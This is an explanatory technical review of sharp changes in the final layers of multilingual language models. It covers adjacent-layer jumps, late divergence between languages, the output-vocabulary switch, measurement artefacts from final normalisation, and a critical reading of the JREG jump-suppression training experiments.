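# Sharp changes in the last layers of multilingual language models: evidence, causes and effects on output

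## How a model's last layers lead to a word, and three meanings of "shift"

A multilingual language model is a neural network that has learned, from text in many languages, to predict missing or upcoming pieces of text. It has a stack of layers, usually between a dozen and a hundred, and researchers can record the vector of numbers that each one outputs. In many pretrained models, these vectors change little from one middle layer to the next and then change a great deal in the last layer or the last few. In the last layers, the vectors for sentences with the same meaning in different languages also become less similar, and the words that researchers decode from the vectors become words of the output language. People loosely call all three changes "shifts", although each comes from a different comparison.

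### From a token to a probability

Most current language models are decoders, which produce text one token at a time and predict each one only from the tokens before it. A token is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B. After each layer, a vector called the hidden state represents each token position.

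A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms each position's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the hidden state. Both add to it, which *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) writes as

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

where $h^{l}$ is the hidden state after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ the output of attention and $m^{l}$ the output of the MLP. The hidden state at any depth is therefore the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

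In the usual "pre-norm" design, each part of a layer normalises only the copy of the stream that it takes as input. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) points out that the stream itself stays unnormalised. Its length grows with depth, so an addition of the same size turns it less in later layers. Adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to a stream of length 10 turns the stream by about 27 degrees, while adding one at right angles to a stream of length 100 turns it by about 3. Small turns in the later middle layers are therefore partly due to the stream's growing length, and a large turn at the end requires an addition comparable in size to the whole sum before it.

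After the last layer, $L$, come two more steps. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, write them as

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W\,\mathrm{RMS}(h_L))$$

The final normalisation, RMS, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The unembedding, $W$, has one row per vocabulary token, and the dot product of a row with the normalised vector is that token's score, or logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

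For the model to give "chat" a higher probability than "cat", the last hidden state has to line up better with the row for "chat". Standard training rewards the model only for the final probabilities, so it doesn't directly require the state at layer $L-1$, or at any earlier layer, to line up with a word.

Much of the older multilingual research used masked encoders instead. The best known are mBERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, and XLM-R, which Facebook trained on web text in 100. An encoder's attention runs in both directions, and it is trained to restore hidden tokens from the words on either side, so its last layers lead to the word at a masked position, not to the next word. These encoders are also "post-norm", meaning they normalise the stream itself after each addition. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) notes that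 this keeps the stream's length bounded in post-norm models generally. Because of these differences, a result about the last layer of XLM-R may not carry over to Llama.

### Ways to compare and decode hidden states

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on direction, and is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A value means little without a baseline. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, ran 10,000 Wikipedia passages through three models and compared the hidden states of different passages. At most depths, the average similarity was around 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B but around 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B. A similarity of 0.8 between an English sentence and its Hindi translation would therefore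 be far above the average in Llama but about equal to it in Pythia.

A few very large coordinates can also dominate a cosine similarity. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and in a successor trained from it. The raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the subset of prompts. After Tsatsos divided each coordinate by its typical spread, it settled near 0.82.

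Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole sets of hidden states, such as those for a hundred English sentences and their French translations. It subtracts each set's average, then builds a 100-by-100 table for each language containing the dot product of every sentence's hidden state with every other. In its common linear form, CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, each treated as one long vector. Subtracting the averages makes CKA ignore any displacement that moves all the French sentences by the same amount. It also ignores rotations of a whole set. Cosine similarity between translations is sensitive to both, so two studies of one model can disagree about whether its languages drift apart and both be right. With small samples, CKA can be high even if the two sets are unrelated, because a few dozen unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are all nearly at right angles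 to each other, which makes the two tables look alike.

The logit lens is one of three further tools for turning a hidden state into something readable. It applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to a middle-layer state, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a probability for every token at that depth.

The tuned lens first applies a linear correction, learned separately for each layer, because middle-layer states may not have the form that the unembedding requires. Researchers train each correction to reproduce the model's final prediction, which pulls the decoded words towards that prediction.

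A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to recover a property of the text, such as its language, from the hidden states at a given layer. High accuracy means that the property can be recovered at that layer, but it doesn't show that the model uses it.

The language found in a model's hidden states can depend on the tool used to read them. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied several tools to the same hidden states and got different languages.

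### Three findings under one name

The adjacent-layer jump is an unusually large change of direction, for one text, between the state that enters a layer and the state that leaves it. Shibata and colleagues measure it with a rescaled cosine. Opinion on how much the last layers contribute has changed. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) cited as an established observation that they often barely update the stream and that earlier layers settle the prediction. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, layers in the second half contribute much less relative to the size of the stream than those in the first, except for the last few.

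In late language divergence, the hidden states of a sentence and its translation become less similar near the end of the model. Researchers measure this by feeding in both sentences and comparing their hidden states at each layer.

Researchers can locate the vocabulary switch by decoding tokens at each layer and noting where the output language becomes dominant, which requires neither angles nor pairs of sentences. When Bayazit and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B translation prompts in which neither language was English, English words often kept a relatively high probability across the layers. In the more multilingual Apertus-8B, the target language became dominant at an earlier layer.

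An invented model with a two-word vocabulary can show how these meanings differ. Its hidden states have three coordinates. The first stands for the meaning "cat", the second stands for language (positive for French, negative for English), and the third is large and unrelated to either word. The score of "chat" is the first coordinate plus the second, and the score of "cat" is the first minus the second. The final normalisation uses equal gains, so it scales both scores by the same factor and doesn't change which word scores higher. The model reads a French text and an English text with the same content, each ending just before the animal's name.

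| What happens | French text | English text | Cosine across a layer, French text | Cosine between languages | Decoded word, French text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump only | (2, 1, 10) → (2, 1, −10) | (2, −1, 10) → (2, −1, −10) | −0.90 | 0.98 → 0.98 | chat → chat |
| Divergence only, over three layers | (2, 1, 10) → (2, 4, 10) | (2, −1, 10) → (2, −4, 10) | above 0.99 each time | 0.98 → 0.73 | chat → chat |
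| Switch only | (2, −1, 10) → (2, 1, 10) | (2, −1, 10), unchanged | 0.98 | 1.00 → 0.98 | cat → chat |

In the first row, the last layer reverses the coordinate that no word depends on. The vector almost reverses direction, but neither the word nor the gap between the languages changes. In the second row, the languages separate in equal steps, each too small to look like a jump. In the third row, the French state moves only slightly, but it crosses the line where the two scores are equal, so the word changes. Real models may show all three shifts together, and for a common reason, but measuring one of them does not measure the others.

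### How the measurement can make the curve

Many researchers extract hidden states with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which returns a list with the embeddings at entry 0 and one entry per layer after that. Hugging Face's documentation page *Model outputs* warns that some models normalise the last hidden state before returning it. Tsatsos checked the code for two widely used model families, Qwen2 and Llama, and found that every layer's entry is the raw stream except the last, which is taken after the final normalisation. The angle between the last two entries therefore measures the combined effect of the last layer and the normalisation.

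The final normalisation divides a vector by a single number, which leaves its direction unchanged, and then multiplies each coordinate by its own gain, which can change its direction. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that Gemma-2's final normalisation weights run from about −1.10 to 81.50. The model adds 1 to each weight before multiplying, so one coordinate grows more than eightyfold while another shrinks to about a tenth and changes sign. Even gains of 1 and 10 would turn the vector (1, 1) into (1, 10), lowering its cosine with the original to 0.77 without any change from the layers themselves.

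The effect is visible in published curves. Schulte and Rügamer found that the length of hidden states rises sharply at the last entry in Llama and Mistral and drops sharply in Pythia. The similarity between unrelated texts also falls there, most clearly in Pythia. They think the final normalisation probably causes the fall in similarity, and they left the last layer out of most of their plots. Because the texts are unrelated, the artefact can look like a late divergence between languages as easily as a jump. A study of translations therefore needs unrelated sentence pairs as a control, to check that their similarity does not fall just as much. The logit lens is also affected, because it normalises a second time when applied to an entry that the library has already normalised.

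Shibata and colleagues define $h_L$ as the state before the final normalisation, which is the right state to use for a claim about the last layer. A replication that uses the library's last entry for Llama measures a different quantity.

Normalisation affects trained probes less than cosine similarity, because a probe can adjust its weights to compensate for a fixed set of gains, while cosine similarity has no weights to adjust. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, probes for sentence structure scored at best 0.776 on raw states and 0.774 on normalised ones, and the two versions differed by more than 0.015 only at the deepest layers. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports a similarly small difference for a fitted linear map, with an error of 0.0004 before the final normalisation and 0.0003 after it.

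Papers also number layers differently. Tsatsos counts from 0, so "layer 27" of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the last one. Shibata and colleagues count from 1, so layer 27 of the same model would be the second to last in their numbering. An error of one layer hardly matters in the middle of the model, but it can invalidate a claim about the final layer.

Studies also differ in which tokens they use. A model produces one hidden state per token, and translations rarely have the same number of tokens, so comparisons across languages usually reduce each sentence to a single vector. Schulte and Rügamer use the hidden state at the final position, while Tsatsos averages the last eight. Shibata and colleagues, who compare a text only with itself, measure the change at each token and average the results. These methods can give different results. For example, if the hidden states of two tokens turn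 in opposite directions, their average may not change even though both per-token changes are large.

The first token is a bad position to measure in a decoder because it can attend only to itself, and in Llama-2 it is by default the same start marker every time. In the Hugging Face forum post *Getting the same embedding from llama 2 class token for any input*, a user had used the state at that position as a sentence summary, which works with encoders, and got an identical vector for every input. Two languages compared there would show perfect similarity at every layer. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports that in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B the first token's direction hardly changes beyond a certain layer, while those of the other tokens keep changing. Including the first token in an average can therefore hide a late change.

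The measurements don't show what causes each of the three findings, or whether it makes the output better or worse. Shibata and colleagues start by assuming that the jump is a defect, a sign that the last layer is doing work the middle layers should have shared. The jump could instead be necessary, because the unembedding requires a state that favours one word in one language, and if the earlier layers have not produced that state, the last layer must. A curve of similarity against depth is consistent with both explanations. To distinguish them, researchers need to change the model, by training it differently or by removing or altering its last layers, and then examine the output text.

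## The jump between adjacent layers: measurements and training experiments

Shibata and colleagues first measured the jump in other groups' models and followed its growth during training. They then trained language models with and without a penalty on the jump and compared the results. Their measurements are good evidence that the jump is common and that training enlarges it, but the evidence that it does harm is weaker. Their explanation, that models with a jump underuse their middle layers, fits some of their own numbers badly.

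### Displacement and jump rate

Shibata and colleagues call the change of direction across layer $\ell$ its displacement. They measure it by rescaling the cosine across the layer:

$$\Psi_\ell = \frac{1 - \cos(h_{\ell-1}, h_\ell)}{2}$$

Displacement is 0 if the direction stays the same, 0.5 if it turns by a right angle and 1 if it reverses. Suppose a layer changes (3, 4) into (5, 0). Both vectors have length 5 and their dot product is 15, so the cosine is 15/25 = 0.6 and the displacement is 0.2. If the layer changes (3, 4) into (3.3, 3.8) instead, the cosine is about 0.997 and the displacement is about 0.001.

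Those two turns are about 53 and 4 degrees. The larger angle is about 13 times the smaller one, but its displacement is more than 150 times as large, because displacement grows with the square of the angle for small turns. A plot of displacement therefore makes the middle layers look less active than a plot of angles would.

The jump rate adds up the increases in displacement from a chosen layer to the last one, $L$, and multiplies the sum by 100:

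$$\zeta_\ell = 100 \sum_{k=\ell}^{L} \max(0,\ \Psi_k - \Psi_{k-1})$$

In a model whose last four layers have displacements of 0.02, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20, the jump rate starting at the last layer is 15, from the rise from 0.05 to 0.20. Starting one layer earlier adds the rise from 0.01 to 0.05 and gives 19. Starting two layers earlier still gives 19, because the fall from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as zero. Since the rate measures increases in displacement rather than its size, the rate starting at the last layer would be zero if the last two layers both turned the state by 50 degrees.

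### The jump in published models

Shibata and colleagues ran 100 samples from LAMBADA through eight published models and averaged the displacement over tokens. LAMBADA consists of English passages from novels, chosen so that a reader needs the whole passage to guess the last word.

| Model | Jump rate from the last layer | From one layer earlier | From two layers earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 22.2 | 28.2 | 28.2 |
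| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.6 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 13.6 | 13.5 | 12.7 |
| Llama-3.2-70B | 10.1 | 15.7 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.50 | 9.00 | 9.36 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 7.16 | 8.48 | 8.87 |
| Layerskip-Llama3.2-8B | 4.62 | 6.64 | 6.94 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.48 | 12.7 | 14.8 |

The model names are copied from the paper, but two are probably errors, since Meta's Llama 3.2 release contained no 70B or 8B model. The DeepSeek-7B row can't be right as printed, because a sum of non-negative terms cannot shrink when more layers are included. The same three numbers would be possible in reverse order.

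A rate of 20.6 for Llama-3.2-1B means the last layer's displacement exceeds the previous layer's by 0.206. The average cosine across the last layer is then at most 0.59, which corresponds to a turn of at least 54 degrees. For DeepSeek-67B, the same reasoning gives at least 31 degrees. Shibata and colleagues treat rates of 10 or more as large, and three of the eight models never reach that level, wherever the sum starts. They found a similar pattern on two other English datasets, Wikitext and ARC-easy (a set of school science questions).

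Gemma-7B is the exception in the table because its displacement rises sharply one layer before the last. Its last-layer rate is still above zero, which means the last layer turns the state slightly more than the layer before it. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model outside the table, has a milder rise two layers before the last. Shibata and colleagues attribute both cases to unusual training: Google raised the share of high-quality text towards the end of Gemma-7B's training, and Microsoft started Phi-2 from the weights of a smaller model. They did not test either explanation. Gemma-2B, from the same family as Gemma-7B, has the highest last-layer rate of all.

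The Layerskip model's developers trained every layer, not only the last, to predict the next word. This training should have removed the jump if the jump were simply the point at which a model first produces a usable prediction, but the jump remained. Without a comparison to the same model trained in the ordinary way, it is unclear whether the training made the jump smaller.

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) independently measured the angle between successive hidden states for about 2 million tokens of web text. In Pythia-410m, the first and last layers turned the state by nearly 90 degrees, while most middle layers turned it by roughly 26. Other Pythia sizes and the Qwen-2.5 models behaved similarly. In OPT, an older family from Meta, the last layer did not turn the state by a large angle on average. Liu and colleagues suspect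 that OPT spreads a fixed final operation over its last few layers.

This confirms the pattern but not its size. A turn of 90 degrees is a displacement of 0.5, and one of 26 degrees is about 0.05, so Liu and colleagues' angles imply a jump rate of around 45 for Pythia. Shibata and colleagues report 11.2 for Pythia 1B and 10.0 for Pythia 12B. The final normalisation could explain much of the gap. Liu and colleagues took their states from the Transformers library's list. Tsatsos found that the last entry in this list is normalised for Qwen2 models. It is probably normalised for Pythia too, because Schulte and Rügamer saw its length drop there. The two studies also used different texts, so the comparison is rough.

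Shibata and colleagues do not say which state they extracted from the published models, so the same effect may inflate some of the rates in the table. They define the last hidden state as the one before normalisation, and when they trained their own models, the penalty had to use the state inside the training code. Those models, with rates between 5 and 7, are therefore more reliable evidence that the last layer itself changes the state's direction.

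*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measures how closely the distances among a set of hidden states resemble distances along the branches of a tree, rather than comparing each state with the one from the previous layer. In most of the models it covers, this measure stays roughly constant through the middle layers and changes sharply at the end, by an amount that depends on the model. A late change therefore also appears in a property other than the angle between adjacent layers' states, but this result doesn't show whether the layers or the normalisation cause it.

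### Growth during training

Shibata and colleagues tested whether the jump comes from the architecture alone, in which case it would be present from the start of training. They used published checkpoints from different stages of training for two model families, Pythia and OLMo. Pythia 1B had a jump rate of 1.03, 2.79, 5.37, 10.4 and 11.2 at successive fifths of its training. The rate also rose from each checkpoint to the next in Pythia 12B (from 1.10 to 10.0), OLMo 1B (from 6.06 to 11.9) and OLMo 7B (from 4.94 to 10.3).

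Normalisation may also explain some of this growth. Its gains usually start at 1, which leaves a vector's direction unchanged, and spread out as training continues. But normalisation in the early OLMo models has no learned gains, so spreading gains cannot explain the growth in those models.

More training means both more text and more updates to the weights. Shibata and colleagues separated the two by training two 170-million-parameter Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens each. The jump rate was 1.93 in the model that received 20,000 updates and 7.24 in the one that received 200,000. The group's Japanese paper, *Transformer事前学習における最終層隠れ状態ジャンプの抑制* (柴田, 矢野 and colleagues, 2026), adds that all settings except the batch size were the same.

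The amount of text alone therefore doesn't determine the jump, but it is less clear whether the number of updates does. The 20,000-update model may have been less fully trained. It had a tenth of the updates, each averaged over ten times as much text, and the learning rate was unchanged, so its weights had far fewer steps in which to move away from their starting values. The number of updates also doesn't predict the jump across models. A fifth of the way through its 2 trillion tokens, OLMo 1B had been trained on more text than Pythia 1B was in its whole run of 300 billion tokens, and had received about as many updates, yet its rate was 6.06 against Pythia's final 11.2. One difference is that Pythia had finished its schedule, in which the learning rate falls towards the end, while OLMo had most of its schedule left.

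### A penalty on turning

The growth curves are consistent with the jump being either a harmful side effect of training or something useful that the model learns. Shibata and colleagues assumed it was a harmful side effect and built a jump-suppressing regulariser (JREG), an extra term in the training loss.

Ordinary training reduces the cross-entropy loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that really comes next. JREG adds a weighted sum of the displacements:

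$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell \Psi_\ell, \qquad w_\ell = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell}}{\sum_{k=1}^{L} e^{\alpha k}}$$

At each update, the training program stores the hidden state after every layer, computes each layer's displacement and adds a weighted sum of the displacements to the loss. The update therefore pushes the model towards both better predictions and smaller displacements. The setting $\lambda$ controls how much displacement counts relative to prediction, and it was 1 in the main experiments. The setting $\alpha$ controls how the weights, which always add up to 1, are distributed across layers. In a 12-layer model, each layer gets a twelfth of the weight when $\alpha = 0$. With $\alpha = 1$, the last layer gets 63%, the one before it 23% and the one before that 9%. With $\alpha = 3$, the last layer gets 95%.

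Shibata and colleagues tried the simpler approach of penalising only the last layer, but the jump moved to the layer before. Prediction depends on where the state ends up, so the model can make the same turn one layer earlier, where it is not penalised. Spreading the penalty over several layers prevents this. Even so, the 12-layer model with $\alpha = 3$ has a small bump in layer 10, where the penalty is already very weak. Displacement rises there from 0.071 to 0.087 before it falls.

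In an earlier paper, *Transformer LLMの内部挙動改善*, some of the same people (柴田, 高橋 and colleagues) had smoothed the late change by training a pretrained model's shallower layers to imitate its deeper ones. The abstract describes this as a way to smooth the change while maintaining performance, a more modest aim than improving it, as JREG was meant to do.

For the JREG experiments, Shibata and colleagues trained Llama-type models of three sizes, with 12, 16 and 30 layers, on 100 billion tokens of English educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu. They tested the models on nine English tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions. With $\alpha = 1$, the penalty reduced the jump rate from 7.24, 5.42 and 5.21 to zero in the three sizes. In the largest model, the last layer's turn shrank from about 32 degrees to about 5.

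| Model | Average score without JREG | With JREG, $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 170M, nine tasks | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| 1B, nine tasks | 55.8 | 56.2 |
| 3.4B, nine tasks | 60.2 | 60.8 |
| 3.4B after instruction tuning, graded by GPT-4 | 4.28 | 4.67 |

For the last row, Shibata and colleagues fine-tuned both 3.4B models on instructions paired with good answers and had GPT-4 grade the models' replies to three sets of prompts. After fine-tuning, the ordinary model still had its jump, at a rate of 5.14, and the JREG model still had none. The penalty did not noticeably increase training time. Memory use rose by 8.5% in the smallest model and 35.6% in the largest because the program has to store every layer's state.

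### How solid the gains are

JREG lowered accuracy on some tasks, which the averages don't show. At 3.4B, accuracy rose from 75.6 to 77.9 on ARC-easy and from 55.9 to 57.2 on LAMBADA, but fell from 76.5 to 75.2 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and from 43.9 to 42.5 on SocialIQA, which has questions about social situations. At 1B with $\alpha = 3$, results got worse on four of the nine tasks.

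The result of a single training run also depends on chance, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. Shibata and colleagues repeated the 170M comparison with ten random seeds. The mean gain was 0.41 points (one-sided p = 0.034), but the ordinary model did better in three of the ten pairs. The gain of 1.0 in the main comparison comes from a seed on which the ordinary model scored 47.5, below its ten-seed mean of 47.9.

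More than half of the 0.41-point mean gain comes from one task, BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. JREG gained 10.1 points on BoolQ with one seed and lost 5.2 with another. About 62% of the answers in the standard BoolQ evaluation set are "yes", so a model that always answered yes would beat nearly all of these models. Differences in BoolQ scores at this model size probably depend more on which answer a model favours than on what it understands. The mean gain over the other eight tasks is about 0.2 points.

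Two tasks did improve consistently. ARC-easy scores rose in nine of the ten pairs, by 1.1 points on average, and scores on SciQ, another set of science questions, rose in nine and tied in one, by 0.9 on average. Luck alone is unlikely to explain this. LAMBADA, the task closest to what the models train for, was slightly worse on average. So at this size, the effect of JREG seems more like a small improvement on science questions than a general increase in ability.

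Shibata and colleagues also trained 170M models on a second collection of web text, WebOrganizer, with five seeds. JREG scored higher with all five, by a reported average of 0.41 points (the printed averages give 0.52). BoolQ alone contributes 0.38 points of the gain.

The 1B and 3.4B models were each pretrained with only one seed. Average scores among the ten ordinary 170M models ranged from 47.3 to 48.5, so chance could easily produce a difference of 0.4 or 0.6 between two single runs, unless larger models vary much less. The instruction-tuning result looks far stronger, with a gain of 0.46 over five seeds and a p-value of about one in 100,000. But those seeds vary only the fine-tuning, and all five comparisons start from the same two pretrained models. They show that this JREG model responds better to instruction tuning than this ordinary model, but not that JREG models do so in general.

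### Did the middle layers do more work?

If the gains are real, Shibata and colleagues would explain them this way: a model with a jump relies too much on its last layer, and discouraging the jump forces the middle layers to contribute more. They draw on earlier findings that removing layers that turn the state only slightly often does little harm to performance, and that some architectural changes that increase these turns also improve performance. Whether a large turn marks an important layer is a separate question, which needs experiments that remove layers. If the explanation is right, the middle layers of a JREG model should turn the state more, and models in which they turn it more should score higher.

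This can be checked in the 170M models, for which Shibata and colleagues published the displacement of every layer at six values of $\alpha$. The middle column of the table below shows the average displacement over layers 2 to 11. All the displacements and the first set of scores come from the models trained on FineWeb-Edu with the same seed.

| $\alpha$ | Share of the penalty on layer 12 | Mean displacement, layers 2–11 | Displacement, layer 12 | Score, FineWeb-Edu | Score, WebOrganizer |
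|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | – | 0.067 | 0.132 | 47.5 | 46.4 |
| 0 | 8% | 0.019 | 0.037 | 48.3 | 46.2 |
| 0.1 | 14% | 0.020 | 0.028 | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| 0.3 | 27% | 0.028 | 0.016 | 48.0 | 47.4 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.011 | 48.0 | 46.3 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.056 | 0.007 | 48.5 | 47.0 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.068 | 0.004 | 48.5 | 46.7 |

The row for $\alpha = 0$ fits the hypothesis least well. A uniform penalty reduced the turn in all 12 layers and cut the average in the middle layers by more than two thirds. The middle layers became much more redundant by Shibata and colleagues' measure, yet the score rose by 0.8 points, which is most of the largest gain in the column. At $\alpha = 1$, one of the two best settings, eight of the 12 layers turned the state less than in the ordinary model. The middle layers turned it more on average only at $\alpha = 3$, and the increase was very small.

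On WebOrganizer the uniform penalty lost 0.2 points, which is more favorable to the hypothesis. But the 0.8 and the 0.2 both come from single runs, and given the spread between seeds, neither means much. The same applies to the order of the other rows. If middle layers need to do more, scores should rise with middle-layer displacement. The data don't show that relationship, but they don't refute the idea either.

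The larger models fit it better. At 3.4B with $\alpha = 1$, most of the first 26 layers turned the state slightly more than in the ordinary model. Layer 14's displacement, for example, rose from 0.036 to 0.040, or from about 22 degrees to 23. The changes in the last layers are much bigger. In the 1B model with $\alpha = 1$, the last four layers had displacements of 0.028, 0.017, 0.009 and 0.004, compared with 0.043, 0.034, 0.036 and 0.091 in the ordinary model. If a small turn indicates an underused layer, JREG has moved the underused layers from the late middle to the very end.

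As further evidence, Shibata and colleagues stopped their models at each layer, used that layer's hidden state to predict the next word, and measured the loss. The JREG models had a lower loss than the ordinary ones at every middle layer. This improvement is real and could help speed up a model by letting it stop early. But the penalty should produce roughly this result whether or not the middle layers do more processing. If the later layers hardly change the direction of the hidden state, then a middle layer's state already points in almost the same direction as the final one, and the unembedding can be applied to it successfully. Shibata and colleagues claim the improvement only for the middle layers, not for the loss of the complete model.

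The small turns in the middle layers may have another explanation. Liu and colleagues think that many middle layers make similar, somewhat noisy corrections, and that adding layers helps by averaging out the noise. In Pythia models of different depths, they found that the average turn of a middle layer fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, while the turns of the first and last layers stayed large. They also fitted a formula to the losses of about 200 models from an earlier DeepMind study, and estimated that the part of the loss that depends on depth also falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. If they are right, a layer with a small turn still contributes to the average, though they agree with Shibata and colleagues that this is an inefficient way to use depth. The last layer could then stand out more in deeper models simply because the same work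 is divided among more middle layers, even if the last layer has taken over none of it.

JREG could also help for reasons unrelated to the jump. It constrains every layer, and constraints on training often improve a model slightly by favouring simpler solutions. Separating these explanations would require a control that restricts the layers about as strongly but leaves the jump in place, for instance by penalising turns in the middle layers only. If that control improved the model as much as JREG, shrinking the jump would not be the cause of the gain. The uniform penalty is only a partial substitute, because it also shrinks the jump. Shibata and colleagues note that they trained only Llama-type models, so the effect of JREG on models with other kinds of normalisation or attention is unknown.

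### English text and multilingual models

These experiments used English text almost exclusively. The LAMBADA passages, the Wikitext and ARC-easy checks, the training text for JREG and the nine tasks are all in English. Pythia and OLMo, in which the jump grew steadily, are mainly English models. The 170M models developed a jump even though they were trained almost entirely on English.

Multilingual training is therefore not necessary for the jump. A model that has hardly seen another language can't be using its last layer mainly to convert an internal English-like state into French or Hindi, so this conversion can't be the general cause, although it could add to the jump in a multilingual model. There is no sign of such an effect in the rates for published models. Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba trained on text in 119 languages and dialects, has a last-layer rate of 7.50, while the mainly English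 Gemma-2B has 22.2. But the two models differ in many other ways, including their number of layers (64 and 18), so the comparison can't rule out that conversion adds to the jump.

Existing measurements on multilingual text don't separate results by language. *LayAlign* (2025) compared each layer of mT5's encoder with the last layer on FLORES-101, a set of sentences translated into 101 languages, and found that the last layer differed markedly from the others. This resembles a jump, but the paper did not compare adjacent layers, and mT5's encoder does not predict the next word.

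Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, came closer. They had reasoning problems translated from English into Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi, and also computed the cosine between neighbouring layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. In Llama, up to ten late-middle layers exceeded 0.95 (a displacement below 0.025), and they called these layers idle. In Qwen2, no layers exceeded their threshold on three of the four sets of problems. But they reported these similarities by set of problems, not by language, and used the translations to compare languages within a layer.

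The missing measurement would be easy to make. A researcher could run the same translated sentences through one multilingual model and record each layer's displacement separately for each language, taking the last state before the final normalisation. If the last layer partly converts a state into the output language, its displacement should be larger for languages that are further from the model's internal representation. This difference should be absent at an early checkpoint that cannot yet write those languages. The experiment would need to control for tokenisation, since a Hindi word often takes more tokens than an English one, and the later tokens of a word are easier to predict than the first.

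## Comparing languages layer by layer: similarity and probes

Researchers have often measured how far apart two languages are at each layer, but rarely how much each layer changes the direction of the hidden state in each language. They usually find that the hidden states of a sentence and its translation become more similar in the early layers, stay similar through the middle and become less similar near the end. Yet probes can identify the language of a text at nearly every layer. Both results can hold because a language signal can be small and still easy to detect.

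### The usual design and the common curve

Researchers usually run a sentence and its translation through the model separately, average each one's hidden states over its tokens, and compute the similarity of the two averages at every layer. *LinguaMap* (2026), for example, uses cosine similarity to compare English prompts with their translations.

In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) applied the design to four 24-layer models they had trained on English and Finnish. Translated sentence pairs made up 0% to 5% of the training text, and this share made little difference to how similar the models' representations of the two languages became. On 2,000 translated news sentences, average cosine similarity rose quickly between layers 4 and 6, stayed high through the middle layers and fell sharply after layer 22.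 If they number the layers from 1, the fall begins one layer before the final normalisation could affect the similarity.

They also compared each Finnish sentence with 50 random English ones. These unrelated pairs had lower cosines than the translations but followed the same curve, which means that much of the curve has nothing to do with translation. In the middle layers, all hidden states point in a narrow range of directions. Translations had a higher cosine than random pairs even in an untrained model, perhaps because names have the same tokens in both languages.

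The late divergence in these models looks much less abrupt when measured with projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA). PWCCA finds combinations of coordinates in the English vectors that rise and fall together with combinations in the Finnish ones, and takes a weighted average of these correlations. The result stays the same if a layer rotates, stretches or displaces all the vectors of one language. On 20,000 translated pairs, PWCCA climbed to about 0.7, stayed close to that until layer 22 and then dropped only slightly. The last layers therefore change the form of the English and Finnish states much more than they change the information the two share.

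Shao and colleagues compared the hidden states for their translated reasoning problems at the last position of the prompt. In both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, similarity between two language versions of the same problem followed the common curve. Similarity between different problems in one language did the opposite, falling in the early layers, staying low and rising at the end. This late rise suggests that language accounts for more of the hidden state in the last layers. If the hidden states were only spreading out there, both similarities should have fallen.

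Using the state at the last position may exaggerate this effect. The model predicts the first word of the answer from that state, and answers to similar problems in one language often begin with the same word. Shao and colleagues also did not compare pairs that differ in both problem and language, whereas Leino and Tiedemann did.

### Abrupt, gradual and missing declines

The late decline is much steeper in some models than in others, and absent in a few. Bhattacharya and Bojar (2024), in *Understanding the role of FFNs in driving multilingual behavior in LLMs*, studied four sizes of XGLM, an older family of decoders trained on the same text in 30 languages. They gave the models English sentences and their translations and measured the distance between the MLP outputs. In the 7.5-billion-parameter model, the distance between languages dropped near layer 30 and then rose abruptly in the last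 two layers, 31 and 32. In the 2.9-billion-parameter model, which has 48 layers, the distance was smallest in the middle and then rose gradually. In the two smaller models, the languages were closest in the final layers.

Training on multilingual text alone therefore does not guarantee that languages diverge in the late layers by this measure. But an MLP's output is only what it adds to the residual stream, and the distance between two vectors depends on their lengths as well as their directions. The distances between hidden states in the same models could change differently across layers.

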